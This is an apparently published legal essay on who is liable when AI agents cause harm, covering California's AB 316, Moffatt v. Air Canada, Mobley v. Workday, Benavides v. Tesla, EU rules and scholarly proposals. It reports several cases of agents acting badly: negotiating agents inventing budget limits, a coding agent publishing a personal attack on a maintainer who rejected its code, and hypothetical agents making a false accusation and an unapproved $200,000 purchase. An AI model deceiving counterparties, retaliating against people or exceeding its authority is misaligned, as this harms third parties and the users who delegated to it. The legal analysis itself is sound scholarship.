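In California, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant cannot argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 316 added this rule to the California Civil Code as section 1714.46, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

The statute targets an argument about independent causes. A careless person can sometimes escape liability if something independent and unforeseeable came between the carelessness and the harm. The California Legislature worried in its final analysis of the bill that defendants might describe an AI system's decisions as such a cause, for instance after the system misdiagnosed a patient.

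The section still lets a defendant raise any other affirmative defence and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault. Under comparative fault, a court reduces or divides liability according to how much each person's fault contributed to the harm. The developer of the owner's agent could argue that the owner caused the false post by instructing the agent to threaten the seller's reputation.

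The banned argument is hard to separate from permitted evidence about foreseeability. The developer cannot argue that it escapes liability because the agent decided on its own to accuse the seller of theft. But it can present evidence that it tested the agent thoroughly and had no reason to expect a refund request to produce a false accusation. Both arguments rely on the agent's unexpected behaviour, and a jury could easily treat the second as a restatement of the first.

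Legislators seem to have noticed the problem. In May 2025 the Assembly privacy committee quoted another committee's view that the bill would prevent defendants from arguing that AI had acted unforeseeably. The Senate amended the bill on 2 September to clarify which defences and evidence remained available, according to a California Legislature analysis (2025). The enacted text expressly allows evidence about foreseeability, so the earlier description now seems too broad.

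The section does not impose strict liability, because the claimant still has to prove every element of the claim. TechNet, a technology industry group, had warned that the bill risked imposing strict liability. The owner can defeat a negligence claim without arguing that her agent acted autonomously, by showing that she gave it narrow instructions and took reasonable precautions. The section also leaves open whether she is vicariously liable for the agent.

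The section also does not help a claimant prove that AI was involved. An allegation is enough for the section to apply, but if the seller's case depends on poor supervision, it still needs evidence that the agent wrote the post. The section creates no presumption about who acted and no duty to keep records. The owner can still argue that a thief used her account, because she would not be blaming the harm on autonomous AI.

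She can still tell the court that the agent wrote the post, because who wrote it is a question of fact, but the section prevents her from using that as a complete excuse. Without the section, she might have defeated a claim based on her own writing by pointing to the agent's involvement, and then a claim based on her supervision by pointing to its autonomy.

The privacy committee said no defendant in California appeared to have tried the autonomy defence, and doubted it would have worked. There appear to be no published rulings under the section yet. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), an article by lawyers at Jones Walker, calls the statute narrow. The statute may matter most in settlement talks, where a weak defence can still help someone who can afford a long case.

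### Air Canada's chatbot

The committee cited a Canadian dispute in which a company did seem to blame its software. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares before booking flights between Vancouver and Toronto. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that correctly stated that the airline did not accept applications after travel.

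Moffatt applied within the 90 days, and Air Canada refused. An airline representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". Moffatt then claimed the difference in price before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Civil Resolution Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care and carelessly made an inaccurate or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers understood the airline to suggest that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

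Rivers also found it reasonable to rely on the chatbot without checking its answer against another page of the same site. He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 dollars with interest and tribunal fees.

Everyone accepted that Moffatt had not been chatting with an employee, but a dispute about that would probably not have changed the result, because Air Canada would ordinarily have been liable if an employee had carelessly given the same advice. When a business answers customers' questions on its own website, its liability depends little on whether a person or software wrote the answer.

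The finding of carelessness is a less useful precedent. Air Canada provided no information about the nature of its chatbot, so Rivers had no evidence of how the airline had tested it. He inferred from the inconsistent answers and Air Canada's weak explanations that the airline had not taken reasonable care. If other courts routinely inferred carelessness from a wrong answer, negligence would come close to strict liability. A company that submitted good testing records might fare better.

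Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Rivers decided the case without an oral hearing. The ruling does not bind American courts. In an email to other legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a "low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, saw it as a modest extension of earlier law on pre-programmed tools. That seems right, because the chatbot was answering questions on the company's own site rather than acting for a customer elsewhere on the internet.

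### When the vendor is the legal agent

A discrimination case in California offers another way to hold someone liable for a program's act. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through screening software made by Workday, and that every application failed, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

American employment discrimination law covers employers and their agents. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal trial court in San Francisco decided that the plaintiff, Mobley, could proceed with his claim against Workday as an agent of the employers that used its software. Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) explains that she dismissed his alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency.

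Lin reasoned that Workday's software did more than apply the employers' criteria in a "rote way", because it allegedly took part in the decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. She also found that the discrimination statutes did not distinguish between delegating this work to software and to a person. The possible legal agent was Workday itself, a company that can accept work, own assets and appear in court, so her reasoning avoids the objection that a program cannot consent to act for anyone. It is also compatible with the Ninth Circuit's later description of Perplexity's Assistant as a tool, because a company can be a legal agent and still use tools.

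Chang (2026) argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that agency law requires the principal to have a right of control, even if it never uses it. Employers can reconfigure Workday's software, audit its results, override individual decisions or end the contract. This is Chang's reply to the objection Workday could raise, that employers don't control how its software ranks people. Chang would not treat a company as an agent if it only supplies a searchable database and does not score candidates. The distinction is sensible, but some products will fall between the two, such as a database that lists the "most relevant" applicants first.

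Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination failed in 2024. The surviving claims concern disparate impact, which means that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group. These claims don't require proof that anyone, including the software's makers, intended to discriminate, or that the software itself had a discriminatory motive.

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed for applicants nationwide who choose to join. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. Workday argues that the age discrimination statute does not give job applicants this kind of claim, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have agreed. According to Chang, the company asked in March 2026 for permission to appeal the point early.

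On 22 June 2026 Lin mostly refused to dismiss the latest version of the lawsuit. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she allowed claims under California law, even for people outside the state applying for jobs elsewhere. She also allowed a claim that the software used signs such as gaps in employment to screen out people with disabilities. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure. She did not decide whether the software discriminated.

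Workday says its tools do not make hiring decisions, so its defence is in effect that people made them. If employers' staff had read each application and chosen whom to reject, the case for treating Workday as a participant would be much weaker. The applicant sees only the rejection, but its timing may be useful evidence. A rejection emailed in the middle of the night, minutes after the application was sent, suggests that nobody read the application.

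### Objective standards for agents without intentions

Mobley can rely on a claim that does not require intent, but many torts do. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that people could escape liability for torts that require intent by having AI do the act. They propose judging AI by objective standards, which do not depend on anyone's actual thoughts, and requiring the responsible people or companies to meet them.

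The law can already treat people as intending what they knew was substantially certain to happen, or compare their conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. Ayres and Balkin would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where the law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, they would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably. Under their approach, replacing a human agent with software would not lower anyone's duty of care.

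One proposal would apply the test for defective design to false statements by language models. Developers would have to take reasonable care in choosing training data, testing the model, filtering harmful output and fixing newly discovered problems. Warnings would help but would not excuse careless design. A company that trains a model, another that adapts it and a third that offers it to the public would each owe a duty suited to its role. Users who publish a model's output would have to take reasonable steps to check it.

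The strongest argument for this approach is that intention requirements often exist to protect human freedom. In American defamation law, a public figure must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Otherwise, people might avoid criticising politicians for fear of making an honest mistake. A program has no such fear, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give its statements the same protection.

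When nobody knows whether an account's owner or her software agent wrote a post, the proposal can give the owner a reason to say that she wrote it. Suppose the account falsely accuses a senator of taking bribes. If the owner wrote the post carelessly but honestly, the senator loses. If her agent wrote and published it on its own, the senator might win by showing that the owner supervised the agent carelessly. Saying "the software did it" would therefore be an admission that helps the senator's case.

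The argument about freedom also has a gap, because a person who uses a program to express her own views can be afraid to speak, even though the program cannot. The higher standard should probably protect an owner who tells her agent what to say about the senator and approves the wording. The case for an ordinary standard of care is much stronger if the agent invented the accusation without her knowledge.

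### Gervais and Nay's five factors

Ayres and Balkin start from the premise that today's programs lack intentions as humans have them. Gervais and Nay think courts should sometimes treat a program's conduct as intentional anyway, since courts already infer intent from behaviour and attribute it to companies. They propose five factors:

- **Autonomy and initiative:** how far the software's conduct went beyond what a person directed.
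- **Goal persistence:** whether it kept pursuing an objective and changed its approach when it met obstacles.
- **Inducement of reliance:** whether its design predictably led people to trust it or become attached to it.
- **Opacity:** whether anyone can meaningfully explain or reconstruct what it did.
- **Deployment context:** whether it worked in a high-risk field or with vulnerable people, such as children.

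Software might meet the test under one legal rule but not another, for example for a tort but not for a crime. Meeting the test would not make the software a legal person. Liability would fall on the developers, deployers or users, depending on what each controlled.

Gervais and Nay support the factors with two experiments. In the first, they ran 50 trials in which an agent had to set up a server despite problems they introduced, such as missing software and file permission errors. The agent often changed its method and sometimes gave up, but never switched to a different goal. In the second, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. They reached agreement every time and regularly used tactics that nobody had told them to use, such as inventing budget limits.

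The negotiation results are more useful in tort because they bear on what users can expect. If agents often bluff when told to get a good price, a company that sends one to negotiate will find it harder to call a false statement unforeseeable. But the experiments covered only two narrow tasks, and an AI coding agent designed them, ran them and did the preliminary evaluation with little human guidance, so they cannot establish how often a commercial shopping agent would lie.

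The factors have no weights, and Gervais and Nay do not specify how many are enough. In the stolen-printer case, the agent went well beyond the owner's instructions, which favours treating the accusation as intentional. But it published only one post, and a review site is not an especially dangerous setting. Two judges could easily reach different results. Lee and colleagues point out that the factors are not an established legal test, and suggest using them to organise evidence and arguments.

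Gervais and Nay would allow a court to draw an adverse inference against a defendant that controlled a system's deployment but cannot explain what the system did. This makes sense for a developer that deleted its records, but it would be unfair to the owner, who never had access to the agent's internal workings. Missing records also would not prove that software acted, because the agent's log would have no record of the post if the owner had typed it herself.

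### Harm that nobody could foresee

One objection to both proposals is that they may hold people liable for harm they could not have foreseen. This objection is especially strong against Gervais and Nay's autonomy factor. Under that factor, the further software departs from its instructions, the stronger the case for giving its conduct legal significance, but a user is also less likely to have expected that conduct.

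Ayres and Balkin have a fairly good answer, because their presumption covers only reasonable and foreseeable consequences. Tort law generally requires the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not its exact details. The owner need not have predicted an accusation about stolen printers. It may be enough that a reasonable person would have known that an agent allowed to publish complaints might invent facts. This keeps their approach close to negligence, and leaves the victim uncompensated if everyone took reasonable care.

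Gervais and Nay accept more liability for surprises, arguing that human agents also surprise their principals and that anyone who delegates a decision takes the risk of how the agent makes it. Principals can often understand the systems they use better than outsiders can. That is a good reason to hold a large deployer responsible, since it can test the software, restrict it and insure against mistakes. It is a weaker reason to hold the printer owner responsible, because she bought her agent as a consumer and could not properly test it.

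For harm that is hard to trace to a particular careless decision, Gervais and Nay suggest compulsory insurance, compensation funds or making the business behind the system bear the cost. These measures could compensate the seller without the fiction that the owner intended or foresaw the post. However, a scheme limited to harm caused by AI would still require proof that AI was involved. If it paid every claim in which software might have acted, it would also pay for things people wrote themselves.

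Gervais and Nay's comparison with animals suggests a compromise. Courts don't need to know what a dog was thinking to hold its keeper liable, and keepers are generally strictly liable if they knew that the animal was abnormally dangerous. A similar rule for software could make a developer strictly liable once it had received credible reports that its agent publishes false accusations. But developers might then deliberately avoid learning about problems, so the rule would have to cover that too.

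## What happens when the human and software parts cannot be separated?

Most tort claims require proof that the defendant's carelessness or defective product caused the harm. That can be impossible when a person and a program leave identical records. Suppose the printer owner and her software agent also control her office heating through one account. On a freezing night, a command from that account turns the heating off, a pipe bursts, and water ruins $30,000 worth of furniture in the flat below. The owner may have turned the heating off without checking the forecast, or the agent may have done it to cut her energy bill because its developer had carelessly left out a minimum temperature. The tenant sues both the owner and the developer.

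The claimant ordinarily has to show, for each defendant separately, that it is more likely than not that the defendant's wrong caused the flood. If the two explanations are equally likely and the owner supervised her agent carefully, the probability for each defendant is only 50 per cent, so he loses against both. The judge may be certain that one of them carelessly caused the flood and still award him nothing. California's AB 316, which stops a developer from blaming an agent's autonomy, doesn't help him because this developer denies that the agent sent the command.

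The tenant would be better off if both defendants had contributed to the flood. A careless act generally counts as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it, and a harm can have several such causes. If the owner carelessly told her agent to cut the bill "however you like", the flood may not have happened without both that instruction and the missing minimum temperature. The tenant could then win against both defendants without showing which cause mattered more.

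### When the claimant cannot identify the wrongdoer

The California Supreme Court created the best-known exception in *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Two men hunting quail fired their shotguns towards a companion at about the same time, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Both had been careless, but nobody could tell whose gun the pellet came from. The court required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury, and held both liable because neither could.

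Both hunters in *Summers* fired, but here the heating account shows only one command. If the agent sent it, a careful owner did nothing wrong. *Summers* helps a claimant with causation only after he has proved that every defendant was careless, so it does not help here if the owner may be blameless. It could apply if she had carelessly left the agent in charge of the heating during a cold spell. She would then be liable whether she or the agent sent the command, and the developer would have to prove that its agent did not send it. That seems fair, since the developer probably has the agent's records. But courts usually expect the claimant to sue everyone who might have caused the harm, which he cannot do if there is a serious possibility that an unknown intruder sent the command.

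Four years earlier, in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), the same court had helped a patient who woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. Because he had been unconscious, he could not say which of the doctors and nurses had hurt him or show that any particular one was careless. The court allowed him to sue everyone who had been in charge of him and called on them to explain the injury. At the retrial, nearly all of them testified that they had seen nothing go wrong. The judge held them liable anyway, and an appeal court agreed.

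The tenant knows as little about the heating command as the patient knew about his operation, and a similar rule would press the developer to produce its records. However, the owner and the developer had not taken responsibility for the tenant together, as the hospital staff had for the patient, and American courts have mostly confined the rule to medical cases. The rule would also be harsh on an innocent owner, who may have no evidence except her word. A court that extended *Ybarra* to software should demand from each defendant only the evidence that defendant could reasonably be expected to have.

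Both sides in *Ybarra* argued about *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), which allows a court to infer negligence from the accident alone. In the classic English case, from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. Barrels rarely fall from windows unless somebody has been careless, and the defendant controlled the warehouse. Turning off the heating in a hard frost also suggests that somebody was careless, but it doesn't indicate who.

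The doctrine works best when every plausible explanation makes the same defendant responsible. If a hotel's night clerk and its software agent share the heating controls, a guest whose room floods might not need to know which of them acted. In a dispute between a user and a developer, the inference does not hold against a user who may be blameless. Product liability law allows a similar inference that an unusual malfunction was caused by a defect, but the tenant would first have to show that the agent probably sent the command. Agents built on language models make some mistakes even when their developers have been careful, so a mistake alone is weak evidence of negligence.

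When two people's wrongs together cause a harm that nobody can divide, traditional joint and several liability allows the claimant to collect all his damages from either of them. Whoever pays can then seek a contribution from the other. This would help the tenant if the owner's instruction and the developer's design had both contributed to the harm. But it would not help him prove that they did, and an owner who had done nothing wrong would not be liable. Many American states have also restricted the rule, so a defendant often pays only for its own percentage of the fault.

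### The European presumptions

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) gives claimants more help by making manufacturers strictly liable for defects in products, including software, marketed from 9 December 2026. Individuals can claim for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial loss or for property they use only for work. The tenant could therefore claim for his furniture, but the printer owner could not use the directive to recover the price of 990 unwanted printers.

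The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. But if the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. It can also order the claimant to disclose evidence that the manufacturer needs for its defence.

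The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as ordered.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

Once a claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is typical of that defect. If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, especially because of technical or scientific complexity, the claimant only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, and the court then presumes them. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

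The broader presumption would probably help the tenant show that an agent without a minimum temperature is defective. It would less clearly help him show who sent the command, because the developer could argue that this question is not technically complex and that the tenant simply lacks evidence. Disclosure may help him more, because the court would presume a defect if the developer withheld its record of the agent's commands. The tenant could then argue that a missing minimum temperature typically leads to burst pipes, so the court should presume causation too. If the court agreed, the developer would have to prove that the owner had turned the heating off.

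These rules pose little danger to a blameless user, because the directive imposes liability on manufacturers and certain other businesses that supply products. But the developer may have to pay for the user's mistake if nobody can prove she made it. If a defect and the user's carelessness both contributed to the harm, the developer still owes the tenant full compensation, although national law may let it recover part of the money from her.

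In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, which could have covered careless users as well as developers. Under certain conditions, it would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had led to an AI system's output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the harm, so the tenant would have needed evidence that the agent sent the command. The Commission decided in 2025 to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so a claim that the owner was careless depends on national law.

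### Who was driving?

Some countries require cars that let a driver and software share control to record which was in control. Since 2017, German law has required cars with highly or fully automated driving systems to store the time and position whenever control passes between the driver and the system. The car must also record when the system malfunctions or asks the driver to take over.

In Germany, a car's keeper, usually its owner, is strictly liable to an injured pedestrian whoever was driving, and must carry insurance, so the pedestrian doesn't have to wait for anyone to interpret these records. The records matter more to the driver, whom the law presumes to have been careless unless he proves otherwise. He can use them to show that the system was in control, though he must also have stayed ready to take over. They could also help an insurer recover what it paid from the manufacturer.

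Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a similar distinction in criminal law. While an authorised self-driving feature is in control, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and generally commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light. She remains responsible for matters such as insurance, and can lose the protection if she fails to take over after proper warning from the car. The protection does not cover ordinary driver-assistance systems, which a person must supervise throughout. A separate 2018 statute requires insurers to compensate people injured by a car that was driving itself, and then lets the insurers claim against whoever was responsible.

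German and British law both assume that control passes between the human and the software at an identifiable moment. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida case, the driver and the software were controlling the car at the same time.

George McGee crashed a Tesla Model S in Key Largo on 25 April 2019 while driving with Autopilot on, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to watch the road. Before the crash, the software had limited the car to 45 miles an hour, but McGee pressed the accelerator and took it to 62 while Autopilot continued to steer. He dropped his phone and reached down for it.

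The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it didn't warn McGee about them or brake. Autopilot shut down about 1.65 seconds before the car hit the Tahoe. The Tahoe then struck two people standing nearby, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

McGee admitted that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. Drivers without Autopilot had run the same stop sign, and one of the claimants' experts conceded that she could not know whether McGee would have picked up his phone if Autopilot had been unavailable. But McGee also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. In three months he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention, and he had often got Autopilot back by parking and setting off again. Tesla had recorded this misuse but had not significantly restricted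 his access.

The claimants did not need to prove that software alone had caused the crash. They argued that a better design would have prevented it despite McGee's mistake. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, they identified three missing features:

- A restriction on the roads where drivers could use Autopilot.
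- A camera to check that the driver was paying attention.
- Automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane.

Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom allowed the claims about defective design and inadequate warnings to proceed. In her view, McGee's admitted carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

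In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent responsible. The jury awarded $59 million to Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million to Angulo, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla's share of that $129 million was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025).

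The percentages express the jury's view of relative responsibility, not how much of the driving McGee and Autopilot each did, so the jury didn't have to separate McGee's foot on the accelerator from Autopilot's steering. The division still had large financial consequences. Under traditional joint and several liability, or under the new EU directive, a manufacturer in Tesla's position would have owed the victims full compensation. As Marquette University Law School notes, if McGee had been the one injured, the same division would have left him with nothing in most states, because those states bar claims by people who were mostly at fault.

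Tesla argued after the trial that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal reported. Tesla has appealed. In its brief, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that braking for obstacles outside the lane could make cars stop suddenly for no reason. The risk of sudden stops is a serious objection to that kind of braking, but not to a camera that monitors the driver. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that three state attorneys general also want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation.

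A more recent Tesla crash shows how much a good record can establish. On 19 June 2026, a Model 3 left the road in Katy, Texas, and hit a house, killing a woman inside. According to Fortune (2026), the driver told police that Tesla's self-driving software was switched on. Less than four weeks after the crash, the National Transportation Safety Board published preliminary findings in *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), which confirms that the driver had engaged the software but says he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 miles an hour when it crashed.

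By then, the victim's family had sued both Tesla and the driver (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). The pedal data badly weakens any claim that the software accelerated on its own, but it does not by itself settle whether a safer design would have prevented the crash after the driver pressed the pedal.

### Treating human and software contributions alike

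Mukherjee and Chang think software agents will often make it impossible to trace a harmful act to its origin. An agent's choices are partly random, and they also depend on what the user has said and how she reacted to earlier suggestions. The agent's suggestions, in turn, change what she asks for. The order for 1,000 printers that followed "fine, get the good price" resulted from both the owner's messages and the agent's.

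One proposal is a principle of "functional equivalence" for cases in which the parties have kept reasonable records but the human and AI contributions still cannot be separated. The law would treat the two as equivalent and stop trying to separate them. In tort, it would place responsibility on those who could control the risk beforehand through their design and deployment choices. Developers might be strictly liable in high-risk fields, and businesses that deploy agents would face broader liability. Developers and businesses could each reduce their liability by showing that they had tested and monitored the system properly.

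One advantage is that courts would be less likely to blame whoever happened to be nearest. Mukherjee and Chang borrow Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Their main example is a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, and the safety driver bore the legal consequences.

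The Uber case illustrates misplaced blame well, but it is a poor example of untraceable causes because investigators could identify what went wrong. They found that the safety driver had not watched the road, the software had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and Uber had assessed the risks inadequately. The difficulty, as in *Benavides*, was deciding who should be held responsible.

Mukherjee and Chang's principle also has a problem that they identify in other proposals. They reject different copyright rules for separable and inseparable contributions because courts would have to settle disputes about which works were separable. But their principle applies only when the origin remains unclear after reasonable record-keeping, so courts would have to settle disputes about that too. For example, the heating developer might argue that a more thorough search would prove that the owner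 sent the command.

Treating the contributions alike also leaves open how a user and a developer should share the cost. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that users could remain responsible for foreseeable misuse under ordinary negligence law. The heating developer would then accuse the owner of misuse, and the court would again have to determine what she did.

For common, less serious harms, they suggest no-fault schemes modelled on the American vaccine injury programme, which presumes that a vaccine caused any listed injury that appears within a set time after vaccination. A scheme for software agents could similarly presume that an agent was involved if it had access to the account when a listed kind of loss occurred. The tenant would be paid quickly, and nobody would need to prove who turned off the heating. But like any fund that paid whenever software might have acted, it would also cover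 many purely human mistakes.

### Looking for the step that went wrong

Yao is more optimistic about tracing. The proposal is to examine the particular step that did the harm, using the interaction log, rather than to classify the whole incident as human or automated. A court would ask four questions:

- Did a person give the agent an overall objective?
- Do the agent's recorded subgoals and actions connect that objective to the harmful step in an ordinary way?
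- Was the step within the agent's stated capabilities and the permissions it had?
- Did the agent take a high-risk step without asking for confirmation, such as one that was irreversible, had legal consequences or affected other people?

Yao compares an agent that pursued the user's objective by unauthorised means to an independent contractor, so the user would usually not be liable. The developer or deployer may be liable for failing to restrict the agent, while a user who knowingly gave it sweeping powers may share the blame. Yao compares an agent that adopted its own objective to an employee on a "frolic", who abandons the job to do something else. In that case the user would not be liable, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

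Yao applies this to an incident that Shambaugh, a software maintainer, reported in February 2026. An operator had reportedly told a coding agent to find bugs, propose fixes, respond to comments and write a blog. After Shambaugh rejected its code, the agent published a personal attack on him without the operator's review. Yao separates the original delegation, which was lawful, from writing and publishing the attack. The operator's liability depends on how much freedom the operator knowingly gave the agent and whether there were warning signs. The developer may be liable for allowing the agent to publish damaging claims without a review.

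The same method works on the mixed printer conversation. The owner wanted printers, buying in bulk was a way to get a good price, and her saved card had no spending limit. But the agent committed her to $200,000 without asking. A court could fault the lack of confirmation without deciding who first thought of buying 1,000 printers.

Mukherjee and Chang's best argument against relying on logs is that even a perfect log could not show where an idea came from. An idea's origin can decide a copyright case, because copyright depends on who created the work. The argument is weaker in negligence, where a court mainly needs to know who failed to take a precaution that would have prevented the harm, and a log can often show that.

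Yao's classification is less precise than its questions suggest. The attack on Shambaugh could have been a crude attempt to get the code accepted, and so an unauthorised means to the operator's objective. It could equally have been retaliation, which would be a new objective. The log might support either description, but under Yao's rule the operator could share liability in the first case and would owe nothing in the second. In either case, strict product liability might not cover damage to a reputation.

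The method also depends on a log. Yao would treat missing or selective records as evidence of a defective design, and would let courts shift the burden of proof to whoever controlled the logging. *Benavides* provides some support for this. Tesla told the claimants that it had never received the full package of crash data from McGee's car. The claimants' experts then recovered the data from the car's computer and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash.

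The *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) found that Tesla had been negligent but had not deliberately withheld the data. Judge Bloom ordered Tesla to pay the claimants' related costs but refused to treat the defect as proven, partly because the claimants had all the data three months before the trial. Their experts could recover it because they had access to the car's computer. If the only record of the agent's commands is on the developer's servers, the tenant has no such access, so he has a stronger case for shifting the burden.

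### Untraceable or badly recorded?

Either the owner or her software agent turned off the heating, and the heating system could have recorded which one did if they had used separate credentials. Much of the uncertainty in disputes over shared accounts is likewise about facts that could have been recorded, and it comes from choices about how to build and use the software.

The order for 1,000 printers is different because the question of who chose that number may have no single answer. Mukherjee and Chang define "fundamental unmappability" as the practical impossibility of reliably attributing parts of an output to a human or a machine, which is a weaker claim than the phrase suggests. They also call for research into how much of a result a person's prompts can statistically explain, which would be pointless if the contributions were entirely untraceable. For example, researchers could rerun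 the printer conversation many times without the owner's last remark and count how often the agent still ordered 1,000. This would give a court some evidence of the remark's influence, but not of whether the owner was careless to make it.

Better records would not help the tenant if everyone had behaved reasonably. Suppose the records show that the owner gave a sensible instruction, the developer had tested the agent thoroughly and included a minimum temperature, and the agent still turned off the heating because of a rare error that nobody could have foreseen. The cause is clear, but nobody was negligent, so the tenant bears the loss unless a product liability rule or a no-fault scheme covers it. This is the best argument for the schemes that Mukherjee and Chang propose, and it applies even when the human and software contributions can be traced.

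## What evidence can show who or what acted?

The printer seller has a record of the login, network address and time. The developer of the software agent may have a record of the instructions and commands, and the owner has her devices and her own testimony. A court usually has to combine several such sources, and whoever holds one may have a reason not to keep it.

### From passwords to server logs

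A login record can't show whether the owner or an agent using her password signed in. A fingerprint check is better evidence that the owner was present, but only at the start of the session. If she touched the sensor at 9 p.m. and stayed signed in, an order placed at 2:14 a.m. has the same proof of identity no matter who or what placed it.

A network address in a data centre suggests that software acted. This can help detect an agent such as one of OpenAI's dots, which browse from OpenAI's computers, but not one that works inside the browser on the owner's laptop, as Perplexity's does. The laptop may record when somebody unlocked the screen or pressed a key. If it shows no keystrokes all night, the owner probably didn't type the order on it, although she could have used her phone. She also controls these records and could delete them.

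Timing can suggest that software acted, because software can fill in a checkout form in under a second and keep working at regular intervals through the night. But a developer can add random pauses to make an agent look human, and a person can schedule an order in advance. Timing also can't show whether an agent followed or exceeded its instructions. Investigators need to check the time zone too, because many servers record universal time. In winter, 2:14 a.m. universal time is 9:14 p.m. the previous evening in New York, when the owner was probably awake.

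The owner's prompts are the best evidence of what she wanted, if the log includes standing instructions from weeks earlier. An approval is weaker evidence because it shows only that someone or something clicked "yes", and an agent that controls the browser may be able to click the button itself. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that a researcher had found hundreds of OpenClaw servers exposed to the internet. OpenClaw is free software for running an agent on one's own computer. An intruder could read months of conversations on such a server, hide messages, or rewrite the agent's replies before the owner saw them. The log could then record the owner's approval for 1,000 printers when her screen showed ten.

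The most direct evidence that software acted is a tool call, the structured command a model uses to operate other software, for example to put 1,000 units in a basket. If the agent's log has a tool call at 2:14:06 and the seller received the same basket a second later, the owner almost certainly didn't type the order. The record can still be incomplete when one agent passes work to another company's agent. Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, says these handoffs typically aren't logged. She would require a record of which agent acted at each handoff, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it.

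The developer's server logs are harder for the owner to alter, but the developer may be a defendant too. As a safeguard, each entry can include a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that deleting an entry later breaks the chain. The developer could still recalculate the whole chain unless it had regularly given the latest code to an outsider. The method also cannot detect an entry that was false from the start. If the owner runs an open model on her own computer, the developer may have no log at all.

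### The attack on a software maintainer

The attack on Scott Shambaugh, which Yao uses as a test case, shows how much public records can establish about who or what acted. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. On 10 February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun, which also used the name MJ Rathbun, proposed a change to make the library faster. In the proposal, crabby-rathbun (2026) described the change as a more targeted fix than an earlier version.

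Shambaugh closed the proposal. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* explains that the project requires a human who understands any new code. Shambaugh had also written up this task as practice for new programmers.

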